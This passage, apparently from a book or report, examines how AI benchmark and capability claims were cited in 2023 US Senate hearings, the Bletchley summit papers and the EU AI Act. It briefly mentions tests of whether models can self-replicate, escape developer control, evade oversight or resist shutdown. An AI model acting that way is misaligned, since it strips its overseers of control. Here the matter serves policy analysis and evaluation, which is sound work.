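Calling the chemistry "advanced" was also generous. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 answered 36 of 60 questions correctly on a local round of the US chemistry olympiad for school students, and GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, answered 24. Murphy gave no source, but his words resemble a claim in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that month by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who said that language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry.

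### The hearing of 16 May 2023

A Senate judiciary subcommittee held its first hearing on AI oversight two months after GPT-4's launch. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, began by playing a recording that imitated his voice. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), software trained on his floor speeches produced the audio, and ChatGPT wrote the words when asked how he would open the hearing. Blumenthal then asked the audience to imagine the same voice endorsing a Ukrainian surrender.

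This demonstration was not a benchmark, since it had no scoring rule or comparison, but Blumenthal needed neither to show that a cheaply made fake could fool listeners. His evidence was weaker when he turned from the voice to the reasoning behind the words. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose its themes, and when it cited his record on consumer protection, he called the "apparent reasoning" impressive. He was right to say "apparent", because a language model's explanation of its own output is also generated text and may have little to do with how it produced the first answer.

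Other senators or their staff had run small tests. Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it and received four arguments on each side. She had also asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Mazie Hirono's staff had an AI system write a speech in her style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and she thought the speech was "really good". Amy Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.

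Each of these examples was a single prompt and answer, so none gives a rate of success or failure, but the senators reported them accurately and did not present them as anything more. In almost three hours, nobody mentioned GPT-4's bar exam result or the phrase "sparks of AGI", and legislators who had seen ChatGPT write their speeches had less need for an exam percentile.

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full judiciary committee, came closest to citing a company's demonstration. He said that a sketch of a website on a napkin could now generate working code. OpenAI had shown something similar at GPT-4's launch, using a drawing in a notebook. Durbin did not mention that OpenAI was demonstrating a feature most users did not yet have.

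### Safety scores in place of exam scores

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2023) relied on safety and accuracy figures, all from OpenAI's own evaluations. He had the exam results available but did not use them to impress the senators.

| Altman's figure for GPT-4 | What OpenAI measured | What a senator would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
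| Refuses over 99% of disallowed requests | Replies to prompts that OpenAI's rules forbid it to answer | Which prompts, and how often a determined user gets round the refusal |
| 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to such requests | The relative fall from the older model to the newer one | How often GPT-3.5 responded |
| 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to be factual | The relative rise in accuracy on questions designed to catch models out | How accurate either model was |

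OpenAI's technical report gives the last figure as a gain of 19 percentage points. If 19 points is a 40 percent improvement, GPT-3.5 must have scored about 47.5 percent (19 ÷ 0.4) and GPT-4 about 66.5 percent, so GPT-4 got roughly a third of the questions wrong. OpenAI chose those questions for their difficulty, and GPT-4 would have done better on everyday ones. Both versions of the figure are accurate, but only the second lets a reader work out that GPT-4 still made many errors, including the kind seen in the invented polling address that Klobuchar raised.

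The refusal figures can be combined in the same way. If OpenAI used the same prompts for both figures, and GPT-4 responded to 1 in 100, an 82 percent fall implies that GPT-3.5 responded to between 5 and 6 in 100. That would be a real improvement on an already low rate. It would reveal little about how the model handles people who try to trick it, and OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that such tricks still worked. Altman's written figures are therefore bare citations, given without the conditions a legislator would need to judge them.

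In his spoken statement he went further, telling the subcommittee that GPT-4 was more likely to be helpful and truthful, and to refuse harmful requests, than any other widely deployed model "of similar capability". The claim may be true, but a comparison with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's own older product, cannot support it. The phrase "of similar capability" also excluded most competing models, since few if any widely deployed models in May 2023 were as capable as GPT-4.

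Altman made one more claim that rested on a benchmark, without naming it. Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English, and Altman replied that GPT-4 was now good at many of them, even "pretty far down the list" when ranked by number of speakers. OpenAI had tested this by machine-translating MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, into 26 languages. GPT-4 did well in most of them, as Altman implied, but the number of speakers was a poor guide to its score. It scored about 77 percent in Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers and which OpenAI had worked on with Iceland's government. It scored 67 percent in Marathi and 62 percent in Telugu, which each have about 80 million speakers or more. Padilla was asking about this kind of neglect, and Altman could have answered him better by citing these scores.

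### Tests as something to require

Most discussion of testing that morning concerned future rules rather than past results. Blumenthal proposed independent laboratories that would give AI products something like a nutrition label. He modeled the idea on the face recognition test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards. He said the test did not solve every problem with face recognition but did give useful information about what the systems could and could not do. He cited the test accurately, and it was the only established public benchmark cited in the hearing.

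Marcus, now a witness, supported the idea but raised the problem of contamination. Companies did not disclose what they had trained their systems on, so a test score might reveal little about how those systems handled anything new. He had made the same complaint about the Sparks paper, and he now asked for scientists to have access to both the models and the data.

Altman suggested a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence. Models would first have to pass specified tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. He did not give the result of a test OpenAI had already arranged, in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit evaluator, found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself without human help. When Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should require a licence, Altman named persuasion and help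 with creating new biological agents.

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's exam scores, did not propose exams as a threshold for regulation. This was sensible, because a model's score on the bar exam has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. But the senators heard about the tests most relevant to regulation before anyone had agreed on how to run them.

### Hawley's study of public opinion

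Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was the only senator to bring a research paper. He held up what he called "Large Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion", named its four authors, and said that a model trained on a particular set of media could predict people's opinions with "remarkable accuracy". He then asked what would happen if campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to steer voters.

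Eric Chu, Jacob Andreas and colleagues (2023) had called their paper *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, without "Large". The difference matters because they used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is far smaller than GPT-4. They trained copies of it further on the output of particular news websites, broadcasters and radio shows. Each copy then filled in the blank in sentences based on survey questions, and the team compared its most probable words with the answers of people who followed the same outlets.

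The surveys covered the COVID-19 pandemic and consumer confidence. The models' answers tracked those of the survey groups, especially for people who followed the news closely. Hawley's enthusiasm had a basis in the paper, which used the phrase "surprising fidelity". He also included the important condition that the method works on the media habits of particular groups.

Hawley's summary of the result was mostly accurate, but he stretched its implications. Chu and colleagues predicted how groups would answer questions. They did not predict votes or try to change opinions. Hawley raised the step from prediction to manipulation as a question, which is a legitimate way for a senator to use a study. But Ossoff then turned to predicting behaviour "at the individual level", and to police asking judges for warrants based on such predictions. Altman replied that nobody knew for sure whether AI could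 make them.

Marcus pointed Hawley to better evidence on manipulation, an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those with the slanted assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had shifted towards it. Marcus got the title slightly wrong and warned that the paper had not yet passed peer review, although it had appeared at a refereed conference in April.

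Hawley was less careful with the open letter. He said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month halt to "any further AI development" and asked whether they were right. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him. Some 27,000 people had signed by then, and they wanted to stop only the training of systems beyond GPT-4. Hawley adjusted his next question accordingly.

Senator Hawley told IBM's witness that her company had announced it was potentially laying off 7,800 people because of AI, and no one stopped him. The figure was speculative, although Hawley introduced it as something that "isn't speculative". IBM's chief executive had told Bloomberg that he expected AI to replace about 30 percent of 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, and that the company would pause or slow hiring for such roles.

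At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". The statement came from a 2015 blog post about extinction. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

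Ten weeks later, Blumenthal opened the second hearing on AI, subtitled *Principles for Regulation*, by raising public fears, this time without prompting. He said that people around the country kept using the word "scary". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he attributed part of that fear to the cloned voice, then spoke of engineered pandemics, human extinction and systems that resist being switched off. The witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

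Russell brought the Sparks paper into the record in his written statement, which cited both the view that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence and the view that language models were stochastic parrots. He represented the paper faithfully, since he gave legislators both the Microsoft team's conclusion and the opposing view of other researchers. In his oral testimony, he defined AGI as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", a stricter definition than Bubeck and colleagues had used. He said that language models did not meet it and called them a piece of a puzzle whose shape nobody yet understood.

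He also described Go programs, supposedly far better than any human, that lose to an average player. This work appears in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which Russell co-wrote. The team trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. It learned to get KataGo to form a ring around a group of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games, although it was a poor player by normal standards.

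People could copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Pelrine was a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank, so "average" exaggerates the result. The correction does little harm to Russell's argument, because KataGo would still have easily beaten Pelrine in an ordinary game, and its record of beating the best humans had concealed a weakness that no strong human player would share. A high average score is weak evidence that a system will withstand someone looking for its weaknesses.

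Russell also told the subcommittee that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but did not explain the figure. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he had imagined AI raising everyone on Earth to a comfortable Western standard of living, which would lift world output about tenfold, from roughly $75 trillion a year to $750 trillion. Valuing the extra $675 trillion a year at a 5 percent discount rate gives $13.5 quadrillion (675 trillion ÷ 0.05). Without its assumptions, this thought experiment sounds like a forecast.

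Arguing for urgency, Bengio told the senators that systems such as ChatGPT had improved so surprisingly fast that it was becoming hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine. As a result, he and other leading researchers, who had once thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, now believed it could come "within a few years or decades". He was especially worried by the shorter timeline, perhaps five years, because governments would not be ready.

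This was expert judgement, and Bengio presented it as such. The inference has a weakness, since a program can imitate conversation well and be bad at much else, as the Microsoft team's arithmetic examples showed. But when the field's results startle people who built it, that is a reason to doubt their earlier, longer timelines. Bengio acknowledged the uncertainty, and his range was wide enough to be consistent with treating the matter as urgent or with waiting.

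### How two to three years became a couple

Amodei gave the most specific warning, based on six months Anthropic had spent with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said that some steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on the internet, and that current systems could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he said, suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them.

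The forecast combined a finding about 2023 with an extrapolation. Anthropic did not publish the detailed results behind the finding, understandably, since they might help an attacker. Legislators therefore had no scores, no human baseline and no way to see how steep the trend was. RAND, an American research organisation, later ran a partial check of the finding with models from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had small teams plan an attack over several weeks, some using the internet alone and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, though with so few teams the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is broadly consistent with the "incompletely and unreliably" of the 2023 finding.

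The extrapolation held up better than many forecasts of the time. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing and only about two months before the start of his two-to-three-year range, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic technical training. This is a weaker claim than "will fill in all the missing pieces", and the company was in effect assessing its own prediction.

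The senators' versions were looser. Blumenthal had read the written statements, and before anyone testified he said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, perhaps less. Amodei had said two to three, and about biology he spoke for Anthropic alone. In the second round of questions Blumenthal went further:

- AI that could fill gaps in a weapon-maker's knowledge became "superhuman AI" that might create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water on its own initiative.
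- Two to three years became "perhaps just a couple of years".
- One company's forecast became something on which "all of you agree".

This is wrong on the four-grade scale because it changes what the forecast was about and who made it. Bengio had told him about an hour earlier that human-level systems might be decades away. Both witnesses politely corrected him. Amodei distinguished the biological risk in two to three years from truly autonomous systems, which he expected to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that human-level systems could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

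Amodei contributed to the compression himself. Near the end he urged Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", a year outside his opening range. That range may have been his central estimate, and 2024 a less likely early date. A listener who remembered only 2024 would have taken away a more urgent message than the one in his prepared remarks.

Blumenthal also cited safety tests as a sign of danger. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both checked whether their models could replicate themselves, so they apparently shared the concern that these systems might get out of control. That inference is sound, but he did not mention that GPT-4 had failed at the task, which matters for judging how dangerous the models were at the time. Marcus had told the May hearing that Auto-GPT, a program that let a chatbot act on the internet, frightened him, but Amodei told the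 July hearing that such programs were "not particularly effective" yet and were worrying mainly as a sign of what would follow.

In an exchange about who should run the tests, Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with an unnamed company's use of graduate students. Amodei declined to criticise anyone and said that a test can look reliable and later turn out not to be. He wanted rules that could change as the tests improved. He also wanted public money for measurement research, because he thought any approval process would be a rubber stamp without it.

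### The Insight Forums

The subcommittee's hearings were public, and its witnesses mostly agreed with one another. From September to December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, where invited experts spoke to senators behind closed doors and submitted written statements that the public could read later. The experts at the December forum on "doomsday scenarios" disagreed about fundamentals.

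Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, told senators that human extinction was likely if developers built smarter-than-human systems without understanding them much better than they did then. He asked for domestic regulation, an international coalition and controls on computing hardware. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, found the arguments that AI would cause extinction vague and feared they would lead to rules that stifled open research. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute, pressed for attention to harms AI was already causing.

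None of these positions depended on a benchmark score. Bourgon's argument concerned whether anyone could control a system that does not yet exist, and GPT-4's exam results could neither establish nor refute it. Ng replied that nobody had described a convincing route to extinction, which was an argument about the burden of proof. The statements are therefore hard to grade. They also gave senators a direct disagreement between people who knew the same evidence, which the July hearing had lacked. The press and public were not in the room, so outsiders cannot tell how senators handled it.

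### Did senators repeat what industry told them?

Leach gives the most detailed account of how claims moved between witnesses and senators. Her study covers six hearings with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recorded testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on the shared understandings of AI that arose in the hearings.

She found three: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. In her account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators adopted them without the qualifications, which made strong regulation look futile or unpatriotic. She also notes that the claims were mostly about the future and came with little evidence that anyone could contest. The May and July transcripts support this. One of her examples, the $14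 quadrillion figure, came from Russell, who was not an industry witness.

The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker, because the senators sometimes voiced them first. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third hearing, in September. Leach also cites Blumenthal's July remark about curing cancer, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that he had already listed "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening remarks in May, before Altman spoke.

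Neither example rules out industry influence, since Blumenthal had met Altman privately before the hearing and companies had been making such promises in public for years. But the examples do show that the order of statements at a hearing cannot by itself establish who persuaded whom. The order fits her argument better on national competition, because Altman called American leadership "critical" in his opening statement, well before Senator Chris Coons raised concerns about Chinese values in AI.

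Her description of the witnesses is also stronger than her list supports. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and at one point counts ten of 16. Her appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them as industry only. Another three are labeled as industry combined with academic or ethics work. One of those three is Marcus, who told senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should.

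Some of this reflects Leach's method. Thematic analysis is good at showing which ideas recur and how speakers phrase them, but it does not measure how common they are. She does not report having a second person code the same passages to check the themes. She also began with theories about how powerful groups shape what others take for granted, which made her more likely to notice deference than resistance. She concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit its developers' power. But Altman agreed in May that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence, and Blumenthal called for enforceable limits on companies in both hearings.

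## The EU AI Act and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

While American senators heard witnesses in 2023, officials in London and Brussels had to describe AI's abilities in writing. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and gave delegates a footnoted background paper. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, under which benchmark results can help determine which developers have extra legal duties.

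### The paper for the summit

A week before the summit, the British government published a three-part report, which it introduced in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main part, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the best models. The second, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. The Government Office for Science wrote the third, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts.

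The eight outside experts who reviewed the discussion paper included Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the US Senate in July, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Officials said that the paper was not government policy, that it focused on evidence for risks, and that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated.

The paper lists twelve things frontier AI could do "with varying degrees of success and reliability". The list includes scoring highly on school and undergraduate exams in many subjects, writing working code, explaining new jokes and solving problems from school mathematics competitions. To show the pace of progress, officials wrote that GPT-3.5 had scored below most humans on calculus questions and that GPT-4 scored around the human median. They also printed GPT-4's answer to the egg-stacking problem from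 Microsoft's Sparks study of an early version of the model.

One caveat was that researchers disagreed about whether models reasoned or mostly combined memorised text with rules of thumb. Models also did worse on reworded questions, stated falsehoods confidently and became less reliable over long tasks. AI agents, models equipped to take a series of actions by themselves, struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

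Officials then warned that frontier AI "could be more capable than evaluations indicate". Better prompts, tools such as web browsers, extra training on good data, and several systems working together could cheaply raise a model's performance after its release. The warning is reasonable, because a test measures a model under only one setup. Eric Martínez had found that a better prompt raised GPT-4's score on the bar exam.

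Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, and the Government Office for Science was more direct about this than any senator had been with Sam Altman at the May hearing. It warned that a model's training data might include the test questions without anyone detecting it, and that developers ran the most extensive evaluations themselves, with limited peer review. It noted that companies cited the bar exam and the Graduate Record Exam as proof of general reasoning, although their models often failed simple problems. It also pointed out that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

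The same office handled mathematics scores with some care. It reported that GPT-4 had ranked in the top 11 percent on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20 percent on the AMC 10, a harder school competition. The second result is even worse than it sounds. OpenAI gave GPT-4's mark as 30 out of 150. The competition has 25 questions with five options each and awards six points for a correct answer, so 30 is the average score for blind guessing. (OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentile, because the organisers had not yet published one.)

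The office was less careful with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It reported that leading models scored above 85 percent but omitted OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4's training data included part of the benchmark's training set. The training set is separate from the test questions, but training on it makes the score weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

The companion *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* focused more on risk, and the Government Office for Science said it had deliberately left out any future that was largely benign. Governments often plan this way, but a delegate could not use the scenarios to judge how likely a bad outcome was. Experts had also reviewed the scenarios quickly to meet the summit's deadline.

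### Three footnotes and a missing one

The footnote for the exam claim cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which supports the claim. GPT-4 earned one of the top two grades on 13 of the 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams and 2 out of 5 on the other two, both in English. The discussion paper omits the conditions, most importantly that OpenAI simulated the exams and oversaw the marking. The claim therefore rates as bare on the four-grade scale. The introduction, which busy delegates were most likely to read, also omits the proviso about reliability.

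The second footnote supports a more important claim, that researchers and users "frequently uncover surprising capabilities" that tests before release had missed. It cites *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported a surprising failure. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as one linking the composer Uriah Hawthorne to a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. After training on facts that gave the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy was close to zero when it was given the name and asked for the description.

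Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify him as her son.

The citation is wrong, probably by mistake, because officials cited the same study correctly twelve footnotes later, as evidence that models sometimes fail in very basic ways to apply what they have learned. The claim itself is still reasonable, and the paper's next paragraph supports it better with the discovery that asking a model to think "step by step" makes it much better at mathematics and logic.

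In the third footnote, officials cited *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, to support the statement that models do worse when someone rewords a question. But Wu and colleagues changed the tasks themselves, for example by asking models to add in base 9 instead of the usual base 10. Models did substantially worse on such variants but usually better than chance, which the team took as a sign of some real ability. Officials stretched this finding and made the models look weaker than the study did, because trouble with a reworded question is a more basic problem than trouble with base 9.

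The calculus claim has no footnote, either online or in the printed version, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). It matches OpenAI's results for AP Calculus BC, where GPT-4 ranked near the middle of the candidates and GPT-3.5 near the bottom. The candidates were pupils who had just finished an advanced calculus course. Most adults could not answer the questions, so "the median human level" understates GPT-4 if readers take it literally. If "human" is shorthand for "human candidate", the claim fits OpenAI's results but lacks a source.

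The egg-stacking figure is weaker evidence. It compares a rambling reply from GPT-2, a mediocre one from GPT-3 and a sensible plan from GPT-4. The two older models date from 2019 and 2020, before OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, and GPT-2 continued the request as if it were part of a blog post. Some of the apparent improvement in understanding may therefore come from training models to answer requests. GPT-4 was clearly the better system, but one example is not enough to measure the difference.

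A timeline of AI achievements that officials took from the research group Epoch has a related problem. It dates the ability to explain new jokes to the Sparks paper of March 2023, but elsewhere in the same document officials credited that ability to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The timeline therefore lists an ability Google had shown a year earlier among the advances of a few months in 2023.

Only some of these errors add to the case for alarm. The faulty footnote supports a warning and the timeline exaggerates the pace of progress, but the loose wording about calculus and rewording understates the models' abilities.

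### What reached the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no exam result, benchmark or named model. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it on the summit's first day.

| Subject | British background papers | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Exams, calculus, competition mathematics | None |
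| Pace | Computing power for training up 55 million times in a decade | A "rapid and uncertain rate of change" |
| Unknown abilities | Models may be more capable than tests indicate | Capabilities "not fully understood" and so hard to predict |
| Limitations | False answers, memorisation, agents that fail most tasks | None |
| Worst case | An existential threat cannot be ruled out, though many experts think it highly unlikely | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
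| Measurement | No universally agreed measures of dangerous abilities | A plan to develop "appropriate evaluation metrics" and testing tools |

The Bletchley Declaration includes the general conclusions but not the evidence on both sides. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether negotiators cut that evidence or Britain never proposed including it. The declaration contains no score that later research could overturn. Its warning of catastrophe does not contradict the British papers, because "catastrophic" covers far more than extinction, but it does not show how divided experts were.

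The closest thing to a capability claim is the definition of frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which appears in both the discussion paper and its annexes. If "today" means November 2023, the definition covers anything as good as GPT-4, and so a growing number of ordinary products. If it means the day someone reads the text, the definition covers only the few leading models, and a system no longer qualifies once rivals overtake it.

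The drafters did not need to choose, because the phrase only identifies where particular risks arise and no binding rule depends on its meaning. The declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring harmful capabilities. It sets no threshold, names no test and appoints no one to decide which models qualify. Governments resolved to cooperate, but the declaration contains no rule that a developer could breach by releasing a model.

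Even the government's own scientists had trouble with the definition. The Government Office for Science wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", but the most advanced models of the day already met it. The office seems to have had in mind a fixed standard of ability, perhaps something closer to AGI, whereas the government's definition only compared models with one another.

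The UK government's notes from the eight roundtables, published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), contain much of the missing caution. One group concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The notes cite no source for this, but "slightly" was prudent, since RAND's later experiment found no significant benefit to teams planning a biological attack.

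Another group agreed that current systems generally failed at planning over time and posed no existential risk, but it thought the evidence insufficient to rule out such a risk from future systems. A third group wanted standardised benchmarks from trusted external bodies such as the new British and American AI safety institutes. A fourth wanted continuous tests of how people use AI in practice, because fixed sets of questions were not enough. These positions come from the chairs' summaries, which no government had to sign.

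### From Bletchley to Seoul

After the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The interim version appeared in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. About 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations.

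The interim report's summary was more careful than the British discussion paper. It said that AI's capabilities were advancing rapidly "according to many metrics", but added that researchers disagreed about whether there had been much progress on fundamental problems such as causal reasoning. It also discussed the limits of benchmarks and other ways of assessing models. A government official looking for a percentile to quote would have found OpenAI's launch announcement more useful, but the summary was a better guide to interpreting such figures.

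Days later, leaders and ministers met in Seoul for the second summit. None of the main texts they issued cited a test score, but the ministers began to describe dangerous abilities in absolute terms. They said that severe risks could come from a model that can meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one that can evade human oversight. Evaluators can at least try to test for these abilities, which the Bletchley wording did not make possible.

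Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. They kept the "match or exceed" definition for the models covered and would choose the thresholds themselves. The promises were voluntary, but they gave test results a new importance, because a company that released a model despite results above its own threshold would have publicly broken its promise.

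### What British parliamentarians made of the claims

In August 2023 the House of Commons science committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance, from bias to existential risk. On existential risk, it said that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if that was a possibility, governments needed to guard against it. The committee did not try to determine whether the AI systems of 2023 justified this fear.

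In February 2024, the House of Lords communications committee compared the likely effects of large language models with those of the internet. It urged the government to focus more on opportunities and on near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and fraud. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

This reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as a warning. The three-year forecast, which runs until February 2027, was fairly safe. The ten-year forecast went well beyond what any test of GPT-4 could show, and experts consulted by the Government Office for Science had put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2025 to never. The peers recognised the problem and asked the government to publish indicators that would give early warning of a catastrophic risk.

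By May 2024 the Commons committee was more worried about who could check companies' claims. It had heard suggestions that some developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, despite the understanding reached around the Bletchley summit. The committee asked ministers to name any company that refused. Without access, the institute would have to rely on the developers' own figures, the weakness government scientists had pointed out the previous October.

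### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to its use. A system that sorted job applications would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. It was unclear where a model that could do both would fit. Member states began discussing general-purpose AI in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, which is usually credited with forcing lawmakers to notice this gap. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI and had been in preparation for months.

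ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament. In April 2023 a dozen of its members, including Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the Act, published an open letter responding to the call for a six-month pause. They distanced themselves from the call's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They called for a world summit and promised rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

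Their main capability claim was that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. They cited no exam score for it, and no benchmark measures policymakers' expectations. The claim was fair, and more modest than the pause letter's claim that AI was starting to compete with people.

Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on all foundation models, however capable. The idea of a stricter tier for the most powerful ones gained support in the final negotiations that autumn. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers. The compromise of December 2023 kept light duties for most general-purpose models and added heavier ones for those with "systemic risk", so negotiators needed a way to tell the two groups apart.

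### Benchmarks as a legal criterion

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also place a model there by decision. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The wording is close to Bletchley's, but the Act requires companies in the stricter tier to test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

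The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers can estimate this figure in advance, so the presumption can apply before anyone has tested the model. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception.

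For a decision of its own, the Commission consults the list of factors in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
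- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the stricter tier. Under a literal reading of Article 51, they are. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, with a significant effect on the EU market through its reach or its potential for harm. The provider's right to argue for an exception gives this second reading some support. If it is correct, no benchmark score could place a model in the tier without further evidence.

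The Act also sets a high standard for the tests. According to recital 111, which explains the thresholds, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This comes close to requiring construct validity. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that many benchmark papers do not even try to demonstrate it.

### How the Commission applies the test

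So far the Commission's guidance has relied more on computation than on benchmarks. The Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect on 2 August, to explain "when and how" companies must comply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can produce text, audio, images or video (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). The threshold for presumed systemic risk stayed a hundred times higher. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* that the Commission had given no exhaustive method for determining systemic risk.

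In the first year, the Commission's AI Office was to help companies comply. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

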